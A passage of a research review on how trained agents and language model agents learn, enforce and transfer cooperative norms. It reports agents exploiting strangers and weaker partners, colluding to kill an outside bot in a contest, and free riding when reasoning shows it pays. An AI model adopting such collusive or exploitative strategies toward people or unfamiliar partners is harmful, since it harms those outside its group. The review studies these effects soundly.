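Dasgupta and Musolesi also trained agents with different combinations of these mechanisms. Punishment by third parties produced more cooperation than punishment by the wronged partner, and the two together produced the most. Yet the agents earned the highest total reward when only the wronged partner could punish. Punishing lowers the reward of both the punisher and the punished, so the most cooperative population need not earn the most reward.

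Yaman and colleagues avoid the problem by making every agent apply the same table of sanctions. Each agent picks a role, such as farmer or hunter, and learns which one earns the most. The table fixes how much an agent in one role must pay or fine an agent in another. A search process makes small random changes to the table and keeps a change if it raises the group's average payoff, minus a penalty for each rule. The resulting tables pay agents to take on necessary roles that would otherwise earn too little. Groups with these tables earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic learners. Because the model assumes that everyone applies the sanctions, it shows only what they can achieve under that condition.

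### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents choose whether to punish. Eight agents walk around a grid for 1,000 steps, eating berries that come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry gives that agent only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty working out which one caused the drop.

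Each agent can also fire a punishing beam, which costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The team trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

- With no taboo, firing the beam only ever loses points.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, an agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who hits a marked agent collects 35 points, for a profit of 15, and the mark disappears.
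- With an extra taboo, eating one particular harmless berry also marks the agent, on exactly the same terms.

Populations with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In the other two conditions, agents first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berries. The order matters because agents learn nothing from a taboo until others enforce it reliably. Once they do, eating poison soon leads to a loss of 35 points, nearly nine berries' worth, which is much easier to learn from than smaller rewards from eating a hundred steps later.

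Adding a second, pointless taboo sped up learning. Early in training, agents with two taboos broke them more often and punished each other more than agents with one. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, although twice as many colours were forbidden, and were consistently better at avoiding the poison. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, relapsed into shooting at unmarked agents, which loses the group 55 points each time.

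Köster and colleagues attribute this to extra practice. Agents use the same skills to spot, approach and aim at a marked agent whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives them more targets to learn on. Further experiments moderately supported this explanation. The benefit tended to be larger with more agents on the grid, more kinds of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect, but it didn't rise steadily with any of them. For example, it was greatest with eight agents in a range from six to ten.

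The advantage in total reward was temporary. When the team divided training into ten stretches, the populations with the extra taboo clearly earned more in the third and fourth (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). Enforcing a useless rule also lowers the group's reward, since even a justified punishment loses the group 20 points. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, keeps the main conclusion that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

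The agents in this experiment have no special motive to uphold rules. The designer decides which berries are taboo, and agents get 15 points for each correct punishment, which removes the second-order problem. The experiment therefore tests how agents learn to enforce and obey the designer's rule, and does not address where rules come from.

### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rule emerge from the group. Their agents can also zap each other. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired, with firing counted as disapproval and not firing as approval. All agents receive the full record, including events they didn't witness, but never see each other's rewards or policies. The team compares this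 to a shared database where drivers could look up what other drivers honk at.

Each agent trains a *classifier* on the record. This is a separate neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would disapprove. The agent then earns an internal reward on top of its points from the game:

- a bonus of α if it zaps someone when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at one half or more;
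- a penalty of β if it zaps someone when the classifier puts the chance below one half;
- nothing if it doesn't zap.

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The agent gets no internal reward for obeying the norm itself. It learns to obey because if it is zapped twice in quick succession, it is temporarily removed from play and loses 10 points.

One of the two test games has sixteen agents and berries in three colours. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster berries of that colour grow, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and everyone would rather eat than plant. The agents therefore have to agree on a colour and share the planting. In the other game, a version of Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution. In both games an agent's body takes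 the colour of the work it last did and turns grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to see.

The team ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the agents with learners without the classifier and internal reward. Groups with the module earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. In the berry game, the leading colour came to fill more than half the field on average. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from whom the agents zapped.

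The team also altered parts of the design in the cleaning game. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. Setting α and β equal reduced the total only slightly. The standard design stops training the classifier after 50 million steps. When the team let training continue, rewards rose sharply early on and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier gets no more examples of misbehaviour and loses the ability to recognise it. Good behaviour in these groups therefore depended partly on fixing early the agents' idea of what the group disapproves of.

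The beam, the visible colours, the penalties and the public record are part of the environment. The classifier and the reward for punishing in line with it are part of the agent. The designer rewarded agents for agreeing with the group about whom to punish, but wrote no reward for planting or cleaning.

### Inferring norms from conduct

Agents can also learn norms without any punishment. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a *norm-augmented Markov game*. A Markov game is the standard mathematical model of several agents acting in a changing world. The norm-augmented version adds a set of possible norms, each a rule that sorts an agent's past behaviour into compliance or violation, and gives each agent a probability for each rule. Agents assume that nearly everyone follows the same rules while otherwise pursuing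 their own interests.

That assumption lets a newcomer learn about rules from ordinary behavior. An agent that walks past ripe apples on someone else's land is acting against its own interest, which is more likely if a rule forbids taking them. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that the rule exists, and each such sighting is twice as likely if it does. Each sighting doubles the odds, so nine of them raise the probability to about 96%.

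In the experiments, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules, such as cleaning a river once it was more than 30% dirty. The learner chose from a list of 68 possible rules and picked up most of the five within 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learners need millions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because this learner started with the list, a working model of the world and a full view of what everyone did, while the agents of Köster and colleagues had to learn even how to interpret what they saw.

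By the end, the learner had found 83% of the rules in force, but only about a third of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning meant nobody ever moved in such conditions. It also doubted a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners, because the farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaners to pay them.

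In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, but duties tied to a role faded even when agents lived 600 steps, partly because newcomers had few examples to watch. Finally, three learners with no established rules to copy converged on a shared set. Each tried out rules it thought might hold, and the others took this as evidence that those rules did hold.

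No agent needed to enforce the rules, because the designers gave each agent an internal penalty for breaking a rule it believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend this choice by arguing that people can often design machines to want to comply. They add that sanctions matter when designers don't control everyone's motives, which would be the usual case outside the laboratory.

| Work | What determines the rules | Why an agent punishes | Why an agent complies |
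|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The designer | The game pays 15 points | To avoid losing 35 points |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | What the group has punished before | An internal reward for agreeing with the group | To avoid losing time and points |
| Yaman and colleagues | A search for high average group payoff | It has no choice | To collect payments and avoid fines |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | What others appear to be following | It doesn't | An internal cost for violations |

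### Whether language models enforce norms

Language models pick up habits from training on human text, so researchers have tested whether they will pay to enforce cooperation without further training. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could sanction each other or one whose members could not, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. In the sanctioning group, a member could spend 1 token to reward another member with 1 token or fine them 3 tokens.

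| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
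| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The output of o1-mini, the worst of them, included the explanation that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. Unlike people, the models that did cooperate enforced cooperation mostly by rewarding contributors. Rewards have the advantage of moving tokens to someone else, while each token spent on punishment destroys four. But a group that never punishes has little to deter a determined free rider, and these models played only against copies of themselves.

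These results do not establish that reasoning makes models selfish. All the reasoning models came from one company, o1-preview was run only once, and all are now old. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found evidence pointing the other way. Groups of models shared a fish stock that regrows more slowly when it is depleted. Agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, saw how well some of the others were doing, and voted each round on a written rule for the group. When fish were plentiful, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sustained its society longest, often to the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at around 30 rounds. One likely explanation is that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put the payoff formula in the prompt, so a model that reasoned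 carefully could work out that free riding earns more, whereas Gupta and colleagues left it out, so careful reasoning helped more with managing the fish.

Gupta and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. Societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about others' success, 17.6 with only that information, and 27.1 with only voting. A shared explicit rule prolonged societies more than the chance to imitate successful neighbours did. The researchers didn't remove punishment from the language-model societies, so these figures don't show what it contributed. They tested that only with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation collapsed faster after they switched punishment off.

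Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared games with and without punishment, using open models that fit on one consumer graphics card. The models played ten rounds of the game described at the start of this section. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, contributions in the last round fell when punishment was available, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishing and did not change in the two that never punished. Most of these models already held their contributions steady or raised them without punishment, so there was little decline for punishment to prevent. Small models also behave erratically. In the prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage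 points.

Other tests suggest that language models punish for reasons other than payoff. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models saw one player divide 30 points unfairly and could give up some of their own points to cut that player's earnings to zero. According to the paper's title, they "prioritise emotion over cost". If so, having to give up points may deter them less than theory predicts, which would ease the second-order problem but could also lead to wasteful punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents did not get drawn into feuds, and the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12.

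The weights never changed in these experiments, as in the selection experiments on language models, so the results don't show whether training under sanctions would give a model a lasting tendency to follow norms. They are evidence only about whether adding sanctions to a system of deployed models would help, which varies by model.

### Enforcement does not choose the norm

The experiments with trained agents all show that whatever makes a group uphold a good rule works just as well for a useless one. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, the taboo on the harmless berry uses the same mark and the same punishment payoffs as the taboo on the poisonous one, and agents learned to avoid both. The training would have been the same if the designer had put the taboo on the most nutritious food on the grid. Yaman and colleagues state the general principle that, given the right norm, "it is possible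 to shape learning in any direction".

Harmful norms can also arise without anyone choosing them. Some groups in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game settled on blue, the colour nobody prefers. Switching to an all-red field would double what half the agents get from each berry and leave the other half no worse off. But if agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifier learns to label planting any other colour as disapproved, and agents are then rewarded for punishing anyone who tries to change the colour. The norm still solves the coordination problem, since a blue field is better than a mixed one in which little grows, but blue is the worst of the three colours to settle on.

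Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that learners can agree on rules without punishment, and that many of these rules were also pointless, probably because the internal penalty for breaking a rule is the same whether or not the rule is useful. The methods all give agents a motive to conform that depends on what the group does and not on the results of conforming.

Some forces do favour better norms. Vinitsky and colleagues saw a little drift away from blue late in training, perhaps because no agent gains from blue. The search that Yaman and colleagues use discards rules that lower the group's payoff. But there the designer supplied the standard for judging norms, the group's average payoff, which leaves out everyone outside the group, so a rule that let a group of AI agents prosper at people's expense would pass.

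Researchers who build norm-learning agents reply that the open content is an advantage, because no designer can list the customs of every place where an agent will work. A self-driving car that learns from honking could adjust to a new city, and people could correct it by honking, as other cars do. If people change their minds about what is acceptable, an agent that follows their approval changes with them, while one with fixed values may not. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that rules about enforcement also vary substantially between societies, so a newcomer has to learn how people punish as well as what they punish.

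The reply is persuasive for agents that live mostly among people with decent norms, but it depends on whose approval the agent learns from. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier treats every recorded sanction alike. If one person shares a road with fifteen automated cars, the cars' habits will dominate the record, and the agent will learn the norms of other machines. The material can also be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) notes that robots trained on children's stories may learn ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. A learner that accepts two false rules for every true one could also end up enforcing customs nobody holds.

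Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose agents that follow learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones based on what each rule is for. That would be closer to how people treat norms, but an agent that judges a rule by its purpose needs a standard other than the group's approval, and someone would have to provide that standard.

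## Transfer to new partners and new games in small trained agents

Most of the experiments so far tested agents with the partners and in the game they trained on. An agent that cleans the river with familiar partners may stop when placed with new ones, and a good partner in one kitchen may be useless in another. To test for transfer, researchers freeze an agent's weights after training and change its partners, its setting or both.

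### Skill and willingness

A test with strangers can measure skill at coordinating or willingness to give something up, depending on the game. Suppose two agents each earn 2 points if they go to the same one of four landmarks. Their interests agree completely, so if they fail to meet, it is because they couldn't predict each other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent may predict its partner perfectly and still defect, because cooperating would lower its own score.

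An agent's score with new partners may not show whether it is willing to cooperate or only skilled at it. When all agents receive the same reward, a selfish agent has the same reasons to help as a generous one, so a high score is evidence only of skill. When rewards conflict, an agent can score highly by exploiting its partners, so researchers also have to check how the partners fared to judge the agent's willingness to cooperate.

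### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set up a standard test with strangers. Developers train a group of agents, the *focal population*, in a game world called a *substrate*, which consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The testers then put some of these agents into the same substrate with a *background population* of bots that they never met in training. A substrate combined with a background population is a *scenario*, and scenarios come in three forms:

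- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, which tests whether newcomers can follow the local conventions.
- In universalization mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, which tests what happens if everyone behaves like that agent.

The score is the focal agents' average reward, usually scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and an agent trained directly on the scenario scores 1. The team made the bots by training networks to perform simple behaviours and combining these with short scripts. One bot, for example, cleans the river only while others are cleaning. Because the substrate stays the same, Melting Pot measures transfer to new partners but not to new games.

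The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. The team tested three learning algorithms, each with selfish agents and with "prosocial" agents that learned from the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is risky for the individual, two of the three prosocial variants matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored close to random play with strangers. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them, much as greedy players exploited the summed-score language models of Piche and colleagues. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

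The three algorithms did about equally well in mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did better than the other two in competitive games such as King of the Hill. In the cooking games, where players depend on each other's work and have few conflicting interests, no agent did better than random play, even in training.

Leibo and colleagues also measured the bots' rewards. Selfish agents had higher focal scores, the official measure, but the unfamiliar bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, except in games that those agents had failed to learn. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, kept the focal score as the main measure. It recommended the bots' rewards as a secondary measure that may indicate how trained agents would affect people.

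### What the public contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023 that used four substrates, including Cleanup and the berry-planting game that Vinitsky and colleagues studied. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 unseen scenarios, and eight beat the best earlier result. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked the teams by focal reward alone.

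The team that won the Melting Pot Contest 2023 wrote its policies by hand. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how they worked in Territory: Rooms, where players earn reward by claiming walls. The team's agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger. They later broke through walls to take territory and tried to shoot the strangers they could reach. The opening sequence works like the green beard in the thought experiment where altruists recognise each other by that trait, and the other bots had no chance to learn to imitate it.

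In Cleanup, some focal agents lined up to identify one another, then got a reciprocating bot to start cleaning while they left to eat apples. The bot's reciprocity made it a good partner but also easy to exploit.

Trivedi and colleagues found that bots often did poorly alongside high-scoring teams, especially teams with hand-written policies. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The organisers concluded that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged such strategies.

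*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the entries using the organisers' tags, which listed the cooperative abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. It estimated how likely each entry was to have each ability and how well it did when a scenario required none. Higher-ranked entries did significantly better where no cooperative ability was needed, while some lower-ranked ones showed more reciprocity and convention following. The estimates for single abilities are rough, because some tags applied to only a few scenarios and the model used only seven of the sixteen tags. But they agree with the recorded behaviour and suggest that the ranking favoured general competence over cooperation.

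### More levels or more partners

Designers can vary the environment, the partners or both during training, in the hope of improving transfer. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) tests both kinds of variety in four games. In Overcooked, two cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver. In Traffic Navigation, eight agents try to reach their goals without colliding. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete. In HarvestPatch, the only social dilemma of the four, greedy picking destroys the apple supply.

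To vary the world, the team had a program generate between 1 and 10,000 levels. Each agent trained with copies of itself and then played on 100 unseen levels. Performance on these improved in all four games, and by about 1,000 training levels the gap between familiar and new levels was close to zero. Familiar levels sometimes suffered, as the Elo ratings (the scale used in chess) for Capture the Flag show:

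| Levels in training | Rating on a familiar level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

In HarvestPatch, the highest earners were agents trained on one level who played among agents trained on 10,000, and the lowest earners were agents trained on 10,000 levels who played among agents trained on one. Training on more levels thus seems to have made agents better co-players without protecting them from worse ones. They may have learned restraint, or they may just have been slower at collecting apples, and we can't tell which from rewards alone.

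To vary the partners, the team trained populations of one to eight agents on a single level, and also populations of sixteen in Capture the Flag. They measured variety with *expected action variation*, roughly the chance that two agents from a population act differently in the same situation. For each pair of agents in each situation, they added up the absolute differences between the probabilities the two agents give to each action and halved the total. If one agent goes left with probability 0.8 and right with 0.2, and another with 0.3 and 0.7, the result is 0.5. Averaging over pairs and situations gives a number between 0, where all agents act alike, and 1, where they always act differently.

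Larger populations behaved in more varied ways in every game, but this improved rewards in only two. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for an agent trained with itself to 936 for a population of two and 1,145 for a population of sixteen. Rewards in Overcooked also rose, with most of the gain coming from adding the second agent. Population size made no significant difference in Traffic Navigation or in HarvestPatch, the one game where interests conflicted (p = 1.0 in both).

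### One partner in many kitchens

Training in varied environments can also help agents cooperate with new partners, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They first used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while standing on different green squares. If the squares never move, one pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and another on the reverse. Each pair does well, but a red agent from one and a blue agent from the other head for the same square. An agent trained against a varied population, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play, can adapt to either habit but fails when the squares move.

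Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with itself and moved the starting points and squares in every episode. This made fixed habits useless, so the agent had to respond to where its partner was going. It scored 0.931 on a layout it hadn't seen, paired with partners from separate training runs. Perfect play would score 0.955.

They repeated the test in Overcooked with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained by two methods that vary the partner but use a single kitchen scored zero. These agents had apparently learned exact movements for one room, such as walking to a particular counter, instead of how to cook with someone.

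Eighty people then played with the agents in two standard kitchens that the many-kitchen agent had not trained in. The many-kitchen agent scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T, a rival method whose agent had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the many-kitchen agent more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of getting out of the way. Further training in a single kitchen improved its play there but made it worse in new ones.

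### Partners written by a language model

Expected action variation counts any difference in actions, so two cooks who walk different routes to do the same job count as different. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) aims to vary what partners are doing and not just how they move. A language model writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who only carries onions, keeps the best ones, and turns each into a program. Another model watches the program play and judges whether it matches the description, and an adviser model suggests corrections until the program matches. A learning agent then trains against the finished programs.

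Ordinary populations can be less varied than they look. In the landmark game, four agents, each trained only with itself, used just 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. In Overcooked, such agents mostly loaded onions and rarely fetched a dish. A learner trained with them almost never had to fetch onions itself, and it struggled when a new partner left that job to it.

In each game, the team tested the trained agents with four new hand-scripted partners that had been withheld from the language models.

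| Game | Average reward, PopGen | Average reward, best rival method | Reward with worst partner, PopGen | Reward with worst partner, best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Gathering food together | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Hunting | 1.59 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Overcooked | 121 | 86 | 31 | 11 |

Average reward clearly improved in the gathering and hunting games. In the other two, the results varied enough between runs to overlap. In Overcooked, agents trained with only one or two kinds of partner failed completely with at least one new partner, and the gains from adding more kinds levelled off after about four.

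The team also had the language model write reward functions instead of programs, and trained partners on those rewards. These partners matched their descriptions in 43% of episodes on average, compared with 66% for the programs. So even a simple style of play was harder to specify through a reward than through a program. The study did not include people, and the new partners followed fixed scripts.

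### What each kind of variety buys

Varying the environment mainly stops agents from memorising a layout, and in games with shared rewards it can also stop them from relying on a private convention. Varying the partners teaches an agent to fill whichever role is open, but the agents that Jha and colleagues tested could do this only in the kitchen they had trained in. Their comparison is biased towards varied environments, because the agents trained with varied partners saw only one kitchen. A fairer test would train both groups in many kitchens and vary the partners for only one group. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work on competitive games where favouring either kind of variety over the other could give worse results.

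The gains with new partners come almost entirely from games in which partners share a reward. The four PopGen games, all the games used by Jha and colleagues, and Overcooked in the study by McKee and colleagues are of this type. Capture the Flag adds opponents, but teammates still win together. These agents are always willing to cooperate because cooperating raises their own reward, so the experiments measure only how well they do it. The skill could also be used for other purposes, and Jha and colleagues note that nobody has properly studied whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm people it has never met.

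Training with varied partners can produce cooperation when interests conflict, as Weis and colleagues showed with a mixed pool of partners in the prisoner's dilemma. But their agents cooperated because they learned to put pressure on one another, which is different from learning to do the work a partner leaves undone in a kitchen game.

### Chicken in XLand

DeepMind's XLand agents learned in a much wider range of conditions. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a simulated 3D world in which a program generates maps, games and co-players, and adjusts them as the agents improve. In later stages the program shifted towards more competitive games and stronger opponents, although no one had specified that it should.

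The researchers tested 13 saved versions of the final agent, from early to late in training, in a form of Chicken. Each player can cooperate or try to dominate, and both do worst if they both try to dominate. Each pair of versions met in 1,000 different worlds. Later versions cooperated more when playing against copies of themselves, even though training had become more competitive. The agents tended to dominate when playing against very early versions.

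One explanation the researchers offer is that cooperation needs two capable players. The pattern also fits an agent that avoids fights with equals and takes what it can from weaker players. If so, the agent would treat a person who reacts more slowly than it does like one of the early versions.

In a second test, an agent could use either of two spheres to reach its goal, and its co-player wanted one of them. Against copies of themselves, later versions increasingly took the sphere that avoided conflict, although this didn't reliably raise their reward. Both spheres were equally far away, so the test doesn't show whether the agents would still avoid conflict if it meant a longer walk.

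Neither test combined unfamiliar rules with a game in which cooperating requires a real sacrifice. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a benchmark released in October, comes closer. Its social dilemmas have hidden mechanisms that change from task to task, so an agent has to learn by playing how its actions affect other agents.

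## Transfer in language models

Anything a small network trained from scratch carries into a new game came from the games it played before. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and advice on how to play it, and its developers have then trained it further to follow instructions. To find out what a social setting adds, researchers therefore have to compare the model with the same model outside that setting, then remove the setting to see whether the effect lasts.

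Models differ widely in how much they cooperate before any intervention. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, and GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. If a researcher placed Claude Opus 4.6 in a friendly group and found it cooperating at the end, the group would explain little of that cooperation.

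Whether a change can last also depends on whether an experiment alters the model's weights or only its *context*, meaning the text it receives, such as instructions, a record of past rounds or written lessons.

### Generous partners

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generous partners make a model more generous. Ten agents played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each started with 10 tokens and chose in every round what share of its current wealth to put into a pot. The organiser tripled the pot and divided it equally, so a contributed token returned 0.3 to its giver and 3 to the group. Some groups included one or two *anchoring agents*, simple programs that always contributed everything. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

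The team also varied whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the group average, and whether they knew that the game would end after round ten. It ran each combination three times, for 108 sessions in total, and changed only the context between them.

Without anchoring agents, contributions started at around 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchoring agent nearly stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as adding one anchoring agent.

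The team then placed each agent in a single game with "9 new strangers", without anchoring agents or any record of earlier rounds. The agent kept only a short summary it had written of its own beliefs. Agents that had spent ten rounds with generous partners did not give significantly more, on average, than agents from ordinary groups (p > 0.05 for both one and two anchoring agents). Giving depended much more on the choice of model. Gemini continued to give a lot, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

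In the one case where the effect carried over to a single game among strangers, GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more if it had come from a group with two anchoring agents and public contributions (p < 0.05). Hu and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to match what others seem to approve of. But an agent that contributed only for its group's approval should have stopped when it left the group. Its summary may still have described a group in which everyone contributed. With so many combinations of conditions, the result could also be due to chance.

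Hu and colleagues also argue that the anchoring agents made the others less willing to cooperate. They asked each agent what it expected the rest to contribute, and found that with two anchoring agents in the group, agents gave about 4 points less relative to their own expectation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap can widen without any agent becoming less generous. If every language model contributes 55%, replacing two of an agent's nine partners with anchoring agents raises its partners' average to 65%. An agent that still contributes 55% then gives ten points less than that average.

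The transfer test is more informative, but it changed the agents' partners and removed future rounds at the same time, so contributing could no longer bring them anything in return. A person who cooperated with friends for ten rounds might also give less in a single game with strangers. The test therefore rules out a strong and lasting habit of giving, but provides little evidence about whether the agents would have cooperated in a second long game.

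### Lessons from earlier games

Agents can also carry written advice from one game to the next. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested whether a series of increasingly complex games would prepare four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) for a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. The agents first played a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, then a four-player version, then a three-round public goods game. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the game logs and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers put at the start of the agents' next prompts without changing the models' weights.

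| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff | Compared with no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Three-round public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Full series in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full series in the planned order | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| Full series in the planned order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 | +18.6% |

Agents given neutral lessons, such as "Consider your options carefully", had played the same games, so the harm came from the content of the strategic lessons. Those lessons recorded that defecting is the sensible choice in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents then applied this advice to a longer game in which cooperation could have worked. One DeepSeek agent cited the earlier games as its reason for defecting, starting in the first round. Madmoun and Lahlou call this *learned pessimism*, and found it in 62% of the reasoning they coded from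 the full series, compared with less than 5% with neutral lessons.

They acknowledge that a series starting with games where cooperation works, or lessons written by people, might have had the opposite effect. Payoff is an imperfect measure of cooperation here because punishment lowers it. The reported cooperation rate was zero with both the strategic and the neutral lessons, so the gap in payoffs probably came from partial contributions or less punishment. A separate batch of the same final game, run without lessons for another comparison, averaged only 184.4, which suggests that the baseline is unstable.

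In one experiment, letting players send one word before choosing raised cooperation in a Stag Hunt among four different models from 0% to 96.7%. All players in a Stag Hunt do best by cooperating together, so they only need to be confident that the others will. In a public goods game with punishment, where players can gain by free riding, one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because agents that announced good intentions became targets for others to exploit. When the multiplier was raised from 1.6 to 4, everyone contributed and payoffs rose slightly.

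### The record of past rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that language model agents often cooperate less when their context holds more of a game's history. Theory suggests the opposite, since cooperation between selfish players depends on remembering what the other did. The researchers had copies of a model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. They told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to aim for long-term rewards. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

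The effect can be extreme. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B never contributed when it saw no past rounds, contributed 75% of the time when it saw two, and 4% when it saw 80. Testing it at only one of these settings could therefore have made it look either selfish or fairly cooperative. Its larger size did not make it more consistent than Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed practically every time in the same game whether it saw two rounds or 80.

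The decline in cooperation came from what the record contained, as with the strategic lessons, and not from the length of the prompt. The team tested this in a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to return some of the gain. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. A single defection provokes another, both stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds, and the model makes each new decision with a longer list of defections in view. Asking the model to reason before choosing often made this worse, apparently because the reasoning went through past defections one by one.

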